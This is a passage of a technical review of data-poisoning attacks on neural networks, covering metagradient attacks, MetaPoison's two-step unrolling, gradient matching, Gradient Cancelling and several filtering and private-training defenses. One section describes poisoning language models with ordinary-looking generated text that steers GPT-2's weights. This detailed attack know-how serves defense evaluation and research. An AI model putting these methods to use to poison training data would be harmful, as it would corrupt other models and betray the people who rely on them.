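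There is good evidence that the gradients then predict real changes. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the training examples from CIFAR-10, retrained a small image classifier on the rest and compared its losses with those predicted from the metagradient. The rank correlation was 0.96, against 0.25 for the best existing method. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights that they trained further on instructions and answers, it was 0.97, and the existing methods did no better than guessing. This is a demanding test, because removing an example is a much bigger change than the infinitely small ones a gradient describes. It is still easier than predicting the effects of poisoning, because the removals were random and the seed stayed the same. An attacker deliberately searches for unusual data and may find some for which the prediction no longer holds.

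### The attack on CIFAR-10

After overcoming both obstacles, Engstrom and colleagues tried an indiscriminate attack. The victim trained a classifier on 40,000 CIFAR-10 photos in 12 passes, and the attacker could change 1,000 of the photos, or 2.5%. Accuracy fell from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack, Gradient Cancelling, shapes the poison around one fixed set of weights. It lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in the same setting.

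The poison also works when the victim doesn't use metasmooth training. It reduced the accuracy of a model trained with an ordinary, non-smooth routine from 92.8% to 82.6%. That drop of about ten points is smaller than the fourteen points under metasmooth training, but still more than ten times the drop from the earlier attack. An attacker can therefore optimize the poison against a metasmooth version of the victim's training and lose only part of the effect.

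On CIFAR-10, both attacks used the same network, budget and goal, but only one did serious damage. Weak attacks may therefore explain much of the resilience that Muñoz-González and colleagues suspected in deep networks.

However, the conditions favoured the attacker. The poisoned images didn't have to look natural, and the attacker could change their labels. Someone who glanced through the 1,000 poisoned CIFAR-10 images might well have noticed many of them. The victim also used no defense, so the result shows how much damage 2.5% of the data can do if nobody checks it, but gives little evidence of how well a filter would have worked.

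### Language models and defended training

Since then, researchers have used exact metagradients mostly to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data. *GUILD* (2026) uses REPLAY to find which recorded demonstrations improve a robot's performance. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) uses the same method to study how models acquire capabilities. It reports that the validity of the results depends on the training recipe, as one would expect if some recipes are smooth and others aren't.

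*Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (Thrush, Park and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work to an attack on a language model. An attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, as they can a pixel, so Thrush and colleagues took the metagradient with respect to the weight of each training text, meaning how much it counts in the training loss. They used each text's metagradient as a reward for a second language model, the generator, which rewrote Wikipedia articles. Texts that pushed the trained model towards the goal received higher rewards, so the generator learned to write more of them.

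In one experiment, they wanted training on the generator's articles to move a 21-by-21 block of weights in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, up or down in the pattern of a QR code. For each of the generator's 200 updates, they trained GPT-2 for 96 steps on 98,304 rewritten articles and differentiated through all 96 steps. Training GPT-2 on the final generator's articles left a QR code in its weights that a phone could scan. In a smaller version of the experiment, which drew the number 67, the articles still looked like normal paraphrases.

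The QR code experiment shows how precisely ordinary-looking text can control a model's weights. Drawing a QR code is not itself a useful attack, but Thrush and colleagues warn that the method could produce subtle poison. They ran the experiment only once because it took so much compute, and when they switched to the larger Llama 3.2, they could differentiate through only one training step. The generator also failed when the differentiated run used plain gradient descent instead of Adam, even when the final model trained on its texts with Adam. None of these experiments involved a defense. *Winter Soldier* (2025) does poison language model pre-training, but it matches gradients on an already trained model instead of differentiating through training.

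As of December 2026, no published poisoning attack appears to take an exact metagradient through a defended pipeline. Boglioni and colleagues come closest, although they were testing privacy. To measure how much a model reveals about its training data, an auditor can add a random half of a set of specially made examples, called canaries, to that data and then guess from the trained model which ones were added. The more often the guesses are right, the more the model must be leaking. Boglioni and colleagues used metagradients to optimize every pixel of the canaries. They differentiated through ordinary training of a small network, then used the canaries on larger networks with private training. In some settings, the optimized canaries more than doubled the leakage that the audit could prove, compared with standard ones.

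So examples optimized without a defense can keep their effect when a defense is present, at least when the goal is for the model to memorize them. In poisoning terms, however, this is a static attack, and it doesn't show how much stronger the canaries would have been if the gradient had been computed through the private training itself. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues leave the same question open for their regression attacks. They tested their poison against several defenses but optimized it on an undefended model, with gradients from shortened training runs. They wanted one attack that works against many defenses, and they acknowledge that an attacker who knew the defense might do better.

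The mathematics doesn't rule out the missing experiment, which is to compute the gradient through defended training. Private training adds random noise, but fixing the seed makes that noise a constant in each step. Its cap on each example's gradient is differentiable except where the gradient's size exactly equals the cap. A filter's keep-or-discard decisions are harder to differentiate through. Nobody knows whether defended training would be smooth enough over the changes an attacker needs to make, but testing this on a small network would take little computation. If the defense lengthens training from one minute to ten, an indiscriminate attack with one seed and 100 outer steps, each taking as much computation as eight training runs, would need 8,000 GPU-minutes, or less than six days on a single GPU.

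## What is lost when only a few training steps are unrolled?

An attacker without the compute to differentiate through a whole training run can differentiate through a few steps of it instead. This method, *truncated unrolling*, produced the first clean-label attack that worked on deep networks trained from scratch. But the truncated metagradient only describes how the poison affects the model a few steps later, and that can differ greatly from the effect on the finished model, which the full metagradient describes.

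### Two steps out of 80,000

In the MetaPoison experiments, the victim makes 200 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 125 photos, which comes to 80,000 training steps. Huang and colleagues differentiate through two of them. The attacker begins with a *surrogate*, a network that stands in for the victim's, and trains it for a while on clean photos. To improve the poison $P$, the attacker copies the surrogate's current weights $\theta_0$ and takes $K = 2$ training steps on data that includes the poison:

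$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \alpha\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(D \cup P;\theta_0), \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 - \alpha\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(D \cup P;\theta_1)$$

The attacker then checks how strongly the weights $\theta_2$ favour "dog" for the parrot, and changes the poison to lower that loss:

$$P \leftarrow P - \beta\,\nabla_P\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(x_t, \text{dog};\theta_2)$$

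Here $\beta$ sets the size of the change, although Huang and colleagues use Adam for this update. If a pixel has moved by more than 8 levels, the attacker brings it back to the limit. The attacker then discards the copied weights, trains the surrogate itself for one more pass on clean photos, and starts again. The attack consists of 60 such updates. An average batch contains only about one poisoned photo, so for each update the attacker repeats the two-step look-ahead on new batches until it has covered the whole dataset. Each update also averages over 24 surrogates at different stages of training.

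Writing out the derivative shows how little of the training process it contains:

$$\nabla_P\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = -\alpha\left[M_1^{\top} + M_0^{\top}(I - \alpha H_1)\right]\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2)$$

The matrix $M_i$ describes how the training gradient at $\theta_i$ changes with the poison's pixels, and $H_1$ is the Hessian (curvature) of the training loss at $\theta_1$. The factor $I - \alpha H_1$ describes how the second step changes the shift caused by the first. With $K = 1$ this factor disappears, so curvature does not directly enter the calculation. In a metagradient through all 80,000 steps, the effect of the first step would be multiplied by 79,999 such factors.

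Huang and colleagues count 5,760 forward and backward passes per poisoned photo, which is 2 unrolled steps, times 2 for differentiating through them, times 60 updates, times 24 surrogates. Making 500 poisoned photos took them about 6 GPU-hours, or 5 if they loaded surrogates they had already trained. Geiping and colleagues count passes through the whole dataset, because the unrolled steps involve clean photos as well as poisoned ones. They also include the surrogates' extra pass on clean data, which makes $3 \times 2 \times 60 \times 24 = 8{,}640$ passes, and the training that brings the 24 surrogates to their starting points, which range from 0 to 23 passes. They give this training as 253 passes and the total as 8,893, but the numbers from 0 to 23 add up to 276, so the total should be 8,916.

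That is as much training as about 45 victims would need. Computing 60 full metagradients, each taking as much compute as eight training runs, would take the equivalent of 480 runs for one seed and 11,520 for 24 seeds. Truncation therefore cuts the compute by a factor of more than 200. The attack still takes too much compute for large datasets. Geiping and colleagues estimate that using it to poison ImageNet for one common network would take more than 500 GPU-days on their hardware.

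With 1% of the training data poisoned, Huang and colleagues succeeded in 40% to 90% of attempts, depending on the network and the pair of classes. The rate was 72% when they tried to make a ResNet20 (a standard 20-layer network) label birds as dogs, with six victims trained for each of ten birds. Success fell steeply when the poisoned share dropped from 1% to 0.1%, although a single altered dog photo sometimes worked. Geiping and colleagues later tested MetaPoison on victims trained with random cropping and flipping of the photos. It succeeded 35% of the time against a six-layer network and 42.5% against an 18-layer one, even though they allowed larger pixel changes (32 and 16 levels, respectively).

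These results show that unrolling two steps can be enough to build a working attack, but not how much stronger the attack would be if more steps were unrolled. That difference matters when an evaluator uses the attack to judge a defense.

### Short-horizon bias

The *horizon* is the number of steps after which the attacker, or anyone else who optimizes a training procedure, measures the result. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) studied what goes wrong when the horizon is short. They wanted to choose the learning rate (the step size $\alpha$) by differentiating through training, and did not study poisoning.

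Their model of training is a *noisy quadratic*, a bowl whose lowest point jumps around:

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i h_i(\theta_i - c_i)^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the curvature in direction $i$, and the centre $c_i$ takes a new random value at every step to imitate drawing a different batch. Suppose the bowl is a long, narrow valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. Large steps make the weights bounce between the sides but also move them along the floor. Cutting the learning rate stops the bouncing, so the loss falls at once. Someone who measures the loss after a few steps will therefore cut the learning rate early, and the weights will then barely move along the floor.

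In this model, the bias arises only if training is noisy and the curvature differs between directions. Both are true of most neural networks. In experiments with real networks, Wu and colleagues found that even a horizon of 100 steps led to learning rates several orders of magnitude too low.

A poisoner doesn't choose the victim's learning rate, so this particular mistake doesn't arise. But directions of low curvature cause a related mistake in poisoning, and this one doesn't even require noise. Suppose the poison adds a constant push $g$ to every training step in two directions, one with curvature 1 and the other with curvature 0.01. Let $\delta_t$ be how far a weight has shifted from the value it would have without poison. With a step size of 0.1, which is also the learning rate in MetaPoison,

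$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + 0.1\,(g - h\,\delta_t)$$

The term $h\,\delta_t$ is the pull of the clean data back towards the original value. After one step, both weights have shifted by $0.1g$. In the second step, the clean data pulls the weight in the steep direction back a little, so its total shift is $0.19g$. The pull in the flat direction is so weak that the total shift there is $0.20g$. Each shift stops growing when the pull balances the push $g$, at $\delta = g/h$.

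| Steps | Shift, curvature 1 | Shift, curvature 0.01 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19g | 0.20g | 1.05 |
| 12 | 0.72g | 1.19g | 1.7 |
| 100 | 1.00g | 9.5g | 9.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.00g | 63g | 63 |
| At convergence | g | 100g | 100 |

After two steps, the two directions look almost equally easy to move, but the poison will eventually move the flat one a hundred times as far as the steep one. An attacker who unrolls only two steps can therefore choose the wrong poison. Suppose that moving the steep weight by one unit lowers the parrot's loss by 1, that moving the flat weight by one unit lowers it by 0.1, and that the 8-level limit leaves room to push only one of them. Pushing the steep weight lowers the loss almost ten times as much after two steps (0.19 against 0.02, in units of $g$), but pushing the flat weight lowers it ten times as much by the end of training (10 against 1).

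The same thing happens with more than two directions. In Roger Grosse's lecture *Bilevel Optimization and Generalization* (2022), unrolling $K$ steps approximately replaces the exact response $1/h$ with $1/(h + \eta)$, where $\eta = 1/(\alpha K)$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $K = 2$, $\eta$ is 5, so differences between curvatures far below 5 have almost no influence on the result. Grosse warns that a solution found this way may stop working if the inner training runs longer, and the victim's training always does.

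The factor of 100 comes from the numbers chosen for the example, and a real network may behave differently. As the network learns to fit the poisoned photos, their gradients shrink and the push fades. Victims also usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training. But large networks have directions in which the training loss is almost flat, and a steady push in one of those directions would keep moving the weights for as long as it lasted.

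Huang and colleagues' experiments show that the loss after two steps predicts the final result poorly. In one test, they poisoned 10% of the data so that victims would label an airplane as a frog, using a loss that falls below zero when the attack succeeds. The two-step loss, averaged over the surrogates, fell from about 9 to about 4 during the first 25 updates of the poison, then levelled off above zero. But when they trained 20 new victims on the poison from various stages, they found that the attack had kept getting stronger for up to 200 updates. An attacker who relied on the two-step loss would have stopped far too early and might have concluded that the attack had failed.

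This also suggests why the attack works despite its short horizon. The attacker looks for poison that moves the weights slightly in a useful direction at many stages of training, and over thousands of steps these small changes add up. But the attacker never measures their combined effect, because the surrogates train on clean photos between updates. Each look-ahead therefore starts from weights the poison has not yet affected, whereas the victim's weights have been changing under the poison since the first pass.

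Huang and colleagues also varied $K$. One step gave clearly weaker poison, two to nine steps worked about equally well, and twelve did slightly better. They recommend two because it takes the least compute in that range, which is sensible for an attacker who only needs a working attack. But the comparison can't rule out short-horizon bias, because twelve steps is still very short. In the example above, going from 2 steps to 12 raises the ratio between the shifts from 1.05 to 1.7, when the correct value is 100. Testing for this bias would require horizons of hundreds or thousands of steps.

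Some indirect evidence suggests that longer horizons help. MetaPoison's indiscriminate version raised the victim's error by only a few percentage points, while the full metagradient attack raised it by fourteen, though under looser limits. *Bilevel Optimization with a Lower-level Contraction* (2022) compares several methods for adding small amounts of harmful noise to a linear model's training data. Its proposed method did more damage than the *single-loop* methods, which alternate between single steps on the inner and outer problems. The methods also differ in other ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon.

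### Are there good reasons to keep the horizon short?

Huang and colleagues give three reasons besides compute for using $K = 2$. They argue that truncation error shrinks exponentially as $K$ grows, that numerical errors build up over long horizons, and that a short horizon prevents the poison from fitting one particular training run.

The claim about exponential error comes from Shaban, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization*. Suppose the training loss curves upwards by at least $m > 0$ in every direction, everywhere, and the step size is no larger than one over the greatest curvature. Then the error of the truncated gradient is at most

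$$\frac{(1-\alpha m)^K}{\alpha m}\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\rVert\,M$$

where $M$ limits how strongly the poison can affect a single step. The bound does shrink exponentially, but the rate depends on the flattest direction. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $m = 1$, it takes 22 steps to reduce the bound tenfold. With $m = 0.01$, it takes about 2,300, and two steps reduce it by only 0.2%. If some direction is completely flat, the bound is infinite.

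Huang and colleagues describe the conditions as mild, but deep networks don't meet them. Shaban and colleagues also prove a more realistic version, which requires upward curvature only around the last part of training, but its bound contains the factor $2^{T-K+1}$, where $T$ is the total number of steps. For $T = 80{,}000$ and $K = 2$, this factor has more than 24,000 digits, so the bound guarantees nothing useful. Both versions also apply only to the last $K$ steps of a completed run, whereas MetaPoison differentiates through two steps at many points during training and never completes a run on poisoned data.

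In the same paper, Shaban and colleagues also show that, under stronger conditions, even a one-step gradient points in a direction that improves the outer objective, and that following it leads to a point where the true gradient is zero. One of these conditions holds automatically for the parrot attack, because the attacker's loss depends on the poison only through the trained weights. In the two-direction example too, the truncated gradient correctly points towards pushing both weights, which would help. But the result assumes that the outer variables can move freely. An attacker limited to 8 levels per pixel has to choose between changes, and that choice depends on the relative sizes of their effects, which truncation gets wrong.

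Truncation worked well in Shaban and colleagues' experiments, often matching the full gradient in half the computing time. But in one experiment, for example, the inner problem was to train a linear classifier with a penalty on large weights, which ensures some curvature in every direction. That problem is much closer to what the theory requires than training a deep network is.

Huang and colleagues support their claim about numerical errors by citing *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* (Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams, 2015). That paper describes rounding errors that come from running training in reverse, which also affect the back-gradient method. Maclaurin and colleagues eliminated them by storing the few bits of information that each forward step discards. REPLAY doesn't have these errors because it never reverses a step.

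The other problem with long horizons is that the ripples can make a correct gradient useless, and more precise arithmetic can't fix this. Maclaurin and colleagues ran into the ripples at high learning rates. In *Gradients are Not All You Need*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) measured a similar effect in small networks trained on handwritten digits, differentiating through training with respect to the optimizer's settings. The variance of the gradient grew only modestly with the number of steps for some settings, but for others it grew exponentially, so averaging over more samples soon became impractical. This is a good reason to avoid long horizons when training is that sensitive, but an attacker can often switch to a metasmooth routine instead.

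Even when training converges steadily, unrolling more steps can at first make the derivative less accurate. *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs, 2026) analyses algorithms in which every step shrinks the distance to the solution by at least a fixed factor $\rho < 1$. Its bound on the derivative's error after $k$ steps includes a term proportional to $k\rho^{k-1}$, which rises before it falls. With $\rho = 0.999$, the term peaks at about 1,000 steps. The error can rise at first because the early steps happen far from the solution, where the derivatives are misleading.

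The remedy is a form of truncation, but a very different one from MetaPoison's. Mehmood and colleagues let the algorithm run for a while, then differentiate through only the later steps. In their example, someone with the resources to run and differentiate through 500 steps would do better to run 800 and differentiate through the last 400. Their proof doesn't cover deep networks, which have no single solution that every step approaches. Even if the advice carries over, following it would mean differentiating through hundreds of steps near the end of training.

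The remaining claim is that a short horizon avoids overfitting to one seed. Huang and colleagues support the use of small $K$ by citing *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning* (Franceschi, Frasconi and colleagues, 2018). In the relevant experiment, the inner problem was a linear model with an exact solution, and the outer problem was to adjust its input features using three validation images for each of 100 kinds of handwritten character. Solving the inner problem less accurately gave better results on new images because the exact method overfitted the small validation set. The experiment did not test whether a short horizon reduces overfitting to the random initial weights or batch order of a deep network.

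MetaPoison's results also show that a short horizon alone doesn't prevent a poison from overfitting to one network. When Huang and colleagues used only one surrogate, the poison was ineffective on new victims. A short horizon isn't necessary to prevent overfitting either. Maclaurin and colleagues differentiated through 100 training steps and used a new seed for every gradient to avoid overfitting to one initialization. An attacker can use new seeds at any horizon.

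### Defenses that act outside the two steps

MetaPoison has no defense in its inner loop, so against a defended victim it is a static attack. An evaluator could add the defense to the two unrolled steps, but how much this helps depends on when the defense acts.

A short unroll suits adversarial training reasonably well, since the search for harmful changes to the photos happens within each step. Private training also acts at every step, but the balance between the poison and the added noise changes over the run. In the flat direction from the example, suppose that the victim adds random noise of typical size $s$ to each gradient. After two steps, the poison has shifted the weight by $0.20g$ and the noise by about $0.14s$. After 1,000 steps, the poison has shifted it by $63g$ and the noise by only about $2s$, because random pushes partly cancel while a constant push adds up. Relative to the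 noise, the poison is then more than twenty times as strong as it was after two steps. An evaluator with a two-step horizon could easily conclude that the noise drowns out the poison.

Differentially private training looks like one of the more effective defenses. Geiping and colleagues found that it could reduce the success rate of their gradient-matching attack to below 15%, but only by lowering accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Their attack did not account for the cap on gradients or the added noise, so one that did might succeed more often at the same noise level.

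A defense that acts late can mislead the evaluator even more. Suppose the victim finishes by training for 100 steps on a small set of trusted photos, which removes the push, and the curvatures stay the same. The steep weight loses a tenth of its remaining shift at each step, so almost none is left at the end. The flat weight loses only a thousandth per step and keeps 90% of its shift. This defense would therefore erase the changes a two-step attacker tends to favour, but leave most of those an attacker with a long horizon would choose. The evaluator would see the two-step attack fail and might think the defense protects much better than it does.

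Other defenses depend on the history of the run. For instance, a victim might record the loss of every photo for the first 20 passes, then discard those that the network was slow to learn. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 125, that decision depends on 8,000 steps of training. A two-step gradient contains no information about how to change a photo so that the victim keeps it. The evaluator can improve the starting points by training the surrogates on poisoned data with the defense switched on, which adds little compute unless the defense itself is slow. The look-ahead then begins from weights that a defended victim might reach, but the attacker still needs another way to find out which photos the victim will keep.

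## Can matching gradients on one trained model replace the training run?

MetaPoison simulates two training steps ahead on each of 24 surrogate networks. Witches' Brew, an attack Geiping and colleagues published later the same year, skips this simulation. The attacker trains one network on clean photos, freezes its weights, and uses only that network's gradients to craft the poison. This takes about a hundredth of MetaPoison's computation on CIFAR-10, and it succeeded more than twice as often in a direct comparison.

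### Copying the parrot's gradient

The attacker can't insert the parrot photo with the label "dog", but can imitate the gradient it would contribute. If the gradients of 500 altered dog photos add up to the same direction, training on them has much the same effect. Geiping and colleagues therefore choose the poison that minimizes

$$\mathcal{B}(P) = 1 - \frac{\langle a,\, g_P\rangle}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert g_P\rVert}, \qquad a = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(x_t, \text{dog};\theta), \qquad g_P = \sum_{x_p \in P} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(x_p;\theta)$$

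*Gradient matching* uses this fraction, which is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and $-1$ if they point in opposite directions. For example, if $a$ is $(3, 4)$, a poison gradient of $(0.3, 0.4)$ has a cosine of 1 even though it is a tenth as long, while $(4, -3)$ has a cosine of 0.

The attacker crafts the poison without training a network on it. The attacker starts with random pixel changes within the perturbation bound, then for 250 steps computes $\mathcal{B}$ on the frozen network and adjusts the pixels to lower it. After doing this eight times in all, each time from new random changes, the attacker keeps the poison with the lowest $\mathcal{B}$.

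The clean photos don't appear in $\mathcal{B}$, and one unrolled training step shows why. If $g_D$ is the gradient from the clean photos, then for a small step size

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta - \alpha(g_D + g_P)\big) \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta) - \alpha\langle a, g_D\rangle - \alpha\langle a, g_P\rangle$$

Only the last term depends on the poison, so the attacker can ignore the clean photos when differentiating. The attacker couldn't do this for a second step, because the poison would already have changed the weights at which the clean photos' gradients are computed. Gradient matching is therefore close to unrolling a single step, except that it matches only the gradients' directions.

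On CIFAR-10, the attack takes 250 steps with each of eight restarts on 500 photos, so it processes a million photos, equivalent to 20 passes through the dataset. Counting these twice for the second differentiation, as in the count for MetaPoison, gives 40 passes, and training the clean network adds another 40. The total is 80 passes, compared with almost 9,000 for MetaPoison. For ImageNet, the attacker can download a trained network and skip the training. Geiping and colleagues poisoned ImageNet in less than four GPU-hours, compared with the 500 GPU-days they estimated for MetaPoison. They changed 0.05% of the images by at most 8 levels, and the attack succeeded against a newly trained ResNet-18 (an 18-layer network) 80% of the time.

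The attacker still needs a separate poison set for each target, or a larger budget. When Geiping and colleagues used one set of 500 CIFAR-10 photos for several targets, the success rate per target was 65% with two targets and 36% with four. The gradients of unrelated targets point in different directions, so the sum of the poison's gradients can't match all of them.

### What the descent proof assumes

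Geiping and colleagues prove that gradient matching works under certain conditions. If the victim's training gradient is at an angle of less than 90 degrees to the parrot's gradient $a$, a small enough training step lowers the attacker's loss. If the cosine also stays above some fixed positive number from some point in training onwards, $a$ shrinks to zero. How small the steps must be depends on the cosine and on the length of $a$ relative to the training gradient. (The proposition as printed has this ratio upside down, but the proof has it the right way round.)

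The weak premise is that the gradients stay aligned throughout training. The attacker aligns them only at the frozen network's weights, whereas the victim starts from random weights and passes through thousands of others. Geiping and colleagues call this their strongest assumption. They argue that alignment carries over to other weights, and point to the extreme case where the attacker can change pixels without limit. The best poison is then a copy of the parrot photo, which is aligned at every set of weights. An attacker who can change pixels by only 8 levels is far from that case.

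The proof also refers to the gradient of the whole training set, while the attacker aligns only the poison's part of it. With 1% poison, the clean photos outnumber the poisoned ones 99 to 1. If the average clean photo pushes the weights away from "dog" for the parrot, the average poisoned photo has to push more than 99 times as hard in the other direction. The cosine ignores the gradient's length, so it doesn't measure how hard the poison pushes. Even if $a$ shrinks to zero, the network may have settled at a point where it still doesn't label the parrot a dog.

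The premise held in the training run that Geiping and colleagues measured. They trained one ResNet-18 on poisoned data and another on clean data, and recorded the average cosine similarity between the target's gradient and each batch's gradient. The average was positive for both networks early in training, but it stayed positive to the end only for the poisoned one. This is good evidence that the premise holds in ordinary training, where the victim follows a path similar to that of the attacker's clean network.

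Even there, gradient matching often fails on some targets. Xu and colleagues tested it on 100 CIFAR-10 airplane photos, trying to move each into all nine other classes, with eight victim models per attempt. The average success rate was 79%, but results varied widely. Every victim gave the wrong label in 59% of cases, while fewer than 40% of victims did in another 17%. They could predict which targets would be hard by training 100 networks on clean data and measuring how often those networks classified each photo correctly. Gradient matching succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 airplanes that these networks got right most often, and 94% of the time on the 50 they got right least often. A plausible reason is that the clean data push hardest towards the correct label for photos that networks learn early and reliably.

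### Why did the cheaper attack do better?

Geiping and colleagues compared the attacks on CIFAR-10 with 1% poison, using ten random targets and eight newly trained victims for each. On ResNet-18, with changes of up to 16 levels, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time and MetaPoison 42.5%, a gap far larger than the error bars. The limit of 16 levels helped gradient matching. With one surrogate, it succeeded 45% of the time on a standard benchmark with 100 targets and a limit of 8 levels. The four older attacks in the benchmark never succeeded against the same network.

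Gradient matching has the same short-horizon bias as MetaPoison, so this advantage doesn't come from modeling training more accurately. In the example with a steep and a flat direction, the parrot's gradient is ten times as large along the steep weight as along the flat one. Poison that pushes only the steep weight therefore has a cosine similarity of almost 1 with that gradient, while poison that pushes only the flat weight has a similarity of 0.1. The attacker would choose to push the steep weight, which is the same wrong choice as with two unrolled steps.

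The better explanation is that gradient matching searches more thoroughly. Each step takes little compute, so the attacker can run 250 of them and use eight restarts. When Geiping and colleagues stopped after 50 steps, the success rate fell from 91% to 40%, about what MetaPoison reached with 60 updates. They also simulated the victim's random crops and flips while making the poison. Without this, the success rate with one surrogate was only 32.5%.

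The cosine objective helped too. Replacing it with the squared distance between the gradients, which also penalizes differences in length, reduced success to 61%. Gradients change greatly in length during training, so a length that is right for the frozen network will be wrong for most of the victim's run. But the squared distance worked better on very narrow networks, so an evaluator should try both.

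MetaPoison may also have been at a disadvantage, because Huang and colleagues had tuned it for changes of 8 levels plus a shift in colour. On a smaller, six-layer network, Geiping and colleagues found that it did worse with a limit of 32 levels than with 16, and reported the 16-level result, 35%. A looser limit can't hurt an attacker who finds the best poison, so MetaPoison's search must have fallen far short of finding it. Better settings might have closed part of the gap.

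An evaluator therefore can't assume that the attack that uses the most computation is the strongest. A rough objective can beat a more faithful one if the attacker optimizes it better. The more faithful objective can still have an advantage when the attacker optimizes both equally well, as in some indiscriminate attacks.

### Choosing the bad weights first

An indiscriminate attacker has no single parrot whose gradient the poison could copy. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, begin instead by choosing weights $w$ that classify badly, then look for poison that makes training stop there. To find $w$, they use an existing method that changes the weights of a trained network directly, by a limited amount, so as to raise its loss. Their attack, *Gradient Cancelling*, then minimizes

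$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lVert\, g_D(w) + \varepsilon\, g_P(w)\,\big\rVert^2$$

Here $g_D$ and $g_P$ are the average gradients of the clean and poisoned examples, and $\varepsilon$ is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. If the sum is zero, gradient descent starting at $w$ stays there. Because $w$ is fixed, the attacker computes $g_D$ once and never retrains. Unlike the cosine, this objective depends on the gradients' lengths, since the poison has to cancel the clean gradient exactly.

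For some weights this is impossible. In logistic regression with two classes, let $t$ be the model's score for a poisoned example's own label. The part of that example's gradient that lies along $w$ is then $-t/(1+e^t)$ (multiplied by the length of $w$), which never falls below about $-0.28$, however extreme the example. Suppose that the clean examples pull the weights back towards zero with an average strength of 0.14 on the same scale. Each poisoned example can offset at most two clean ones, so the attacker needs at least half as many poisoned examples as clean ones. In general,

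$$\varepsilon \ge \tau = \frac{\langle w,\, g_D(w)\rangle}{0.28}$$

or zero if the right-hand side is negative. An attacker who can choose the examples freely can reach $w$ with any budget above this threshold. In least-squares regression there is no such threshold, because one example can pull arbitrarily hard.

For neural networks, Lu and colleagues prove that a budget below a similar threshold is too small, but they don't prove that a budget above it is enough. Even if the gradient at $w$ is zero, training from random weights may not end at $w$.

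In Lu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the chosen weights lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 21.7 percentage points, but the threshold for making training stop at those weights was 129%, or 1.29 poisoned photos for every clean one. With 3% poison, Gradient Cancelling couldn't make training stop there, but it still lowered accuracy by 13.7 points. Gradient matching, which they adapted to the same goal by reversing the loss, lowered it by 6.0 points.

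Changing a single prediction takes much less poison. Xu and colleagues calculated a looser version of the threshold for weights that mislabel one CIFAR-10 photo, and got averages between 0.04% and 0.34%, depending on the classes. By the same formula, the weights Lu and colleagues chose would still require tens of percent poison. This helps explain why targeted attacks often succeed with 1% poison while indiscriminate attacks are less effective.

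The 13.7-point drop is far larger than the one Engstrom and colleagues measured when they tested Gradient Cancelling. They attribute the difference to their requirement that every pixel in a poisoned image stay within the normal range. Lu and colleagues had seen a milder effect on handwritten digits, where restricting the poison to the range of the clean data reduced the damage to a small convolutional network from 9.6 points to 5.9. Engstrom and colleagues' full metagradient attack still did serious damage under their pixel requirement, so here the attack that took more computation was also much stronger.

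### Which gradient should the attacker match under a defense?

A defended victim may not follow the ordinary gradient. In adversarial training, for example, the weights follow the gradient of the loss on altered photos, and with a filter, only the photos that pass it contribute. An adaptive attacker should therefore replace $g_P$ with the poison's contribution to the defended victim's update. The frozen network should also have been trained with the defense, because the defense may change the weights. This requires one defended training run (ten GPU-minutes in the 222-GPU-day example) plus the matching, which may also be slower.

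Recent tests mostly use attacks that aren't adapted to the defense. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) replaces the average gradient in each training step with an estimate that a few unusual gradients can't shift far. This reduced the success rate of gradient matching on handwritten digits from 87% to 4.2%, but the attack used its default settings, so the poison matched an average that the victim no longer computed.

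Similarly, *PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) passes every photo through a network that rebuilds it from a fixed set of 512 learned patterns. This cut the attack's success rate from 44% to 0%. JPEG compression also cut it to 0%, but reduced accuracy more. Small pixel changes tuned for the original photos evidently stop working after even simple processing. An attacker who matched the gradients of the processed photos might do better, but the rounding to fixed patterns makes those gradients hard to use.

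*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) tests several filters on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned photos made by the standard recipe. Its own filter, also called SAGE, compares each photo with 22 that an expert has checked, two of them poisoned. Deep k-NN removes photos whose labels disagree with those of similar photos, Meta-Sift removes the 1,000 it ranks as most suspicious, and EPIC removes photos whose gradients are isolated from the rest. The results below are averages over 20 trials, with changes of up to 16 levels.

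| Defense | Photos removed | Poisoned photos among them | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95% | 94.9% |
| SAGE | 897 | 480 | 5% | 89.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 225 | 39 | 10% | 90.1% |
| Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 51 | 40% | 89.5% |
| EPIC | 20,174 | 60 | 5% | 87.9% |

SAGE found nearly all the poison, so the attack's low success rate against it is unsurprising. Deep k-NN's result is harder to explain, because it left 461 of the 500 poisoned photos in place, yet the attack almost stopped working. Removing 225 of 50,000 photos also shouldn't lower accuracy by almost five points. This suggests that the defended victims' training differed from the undefended victims' in some other way, and that this difference, rather than the filter, caused much of the drop in the attack's success.

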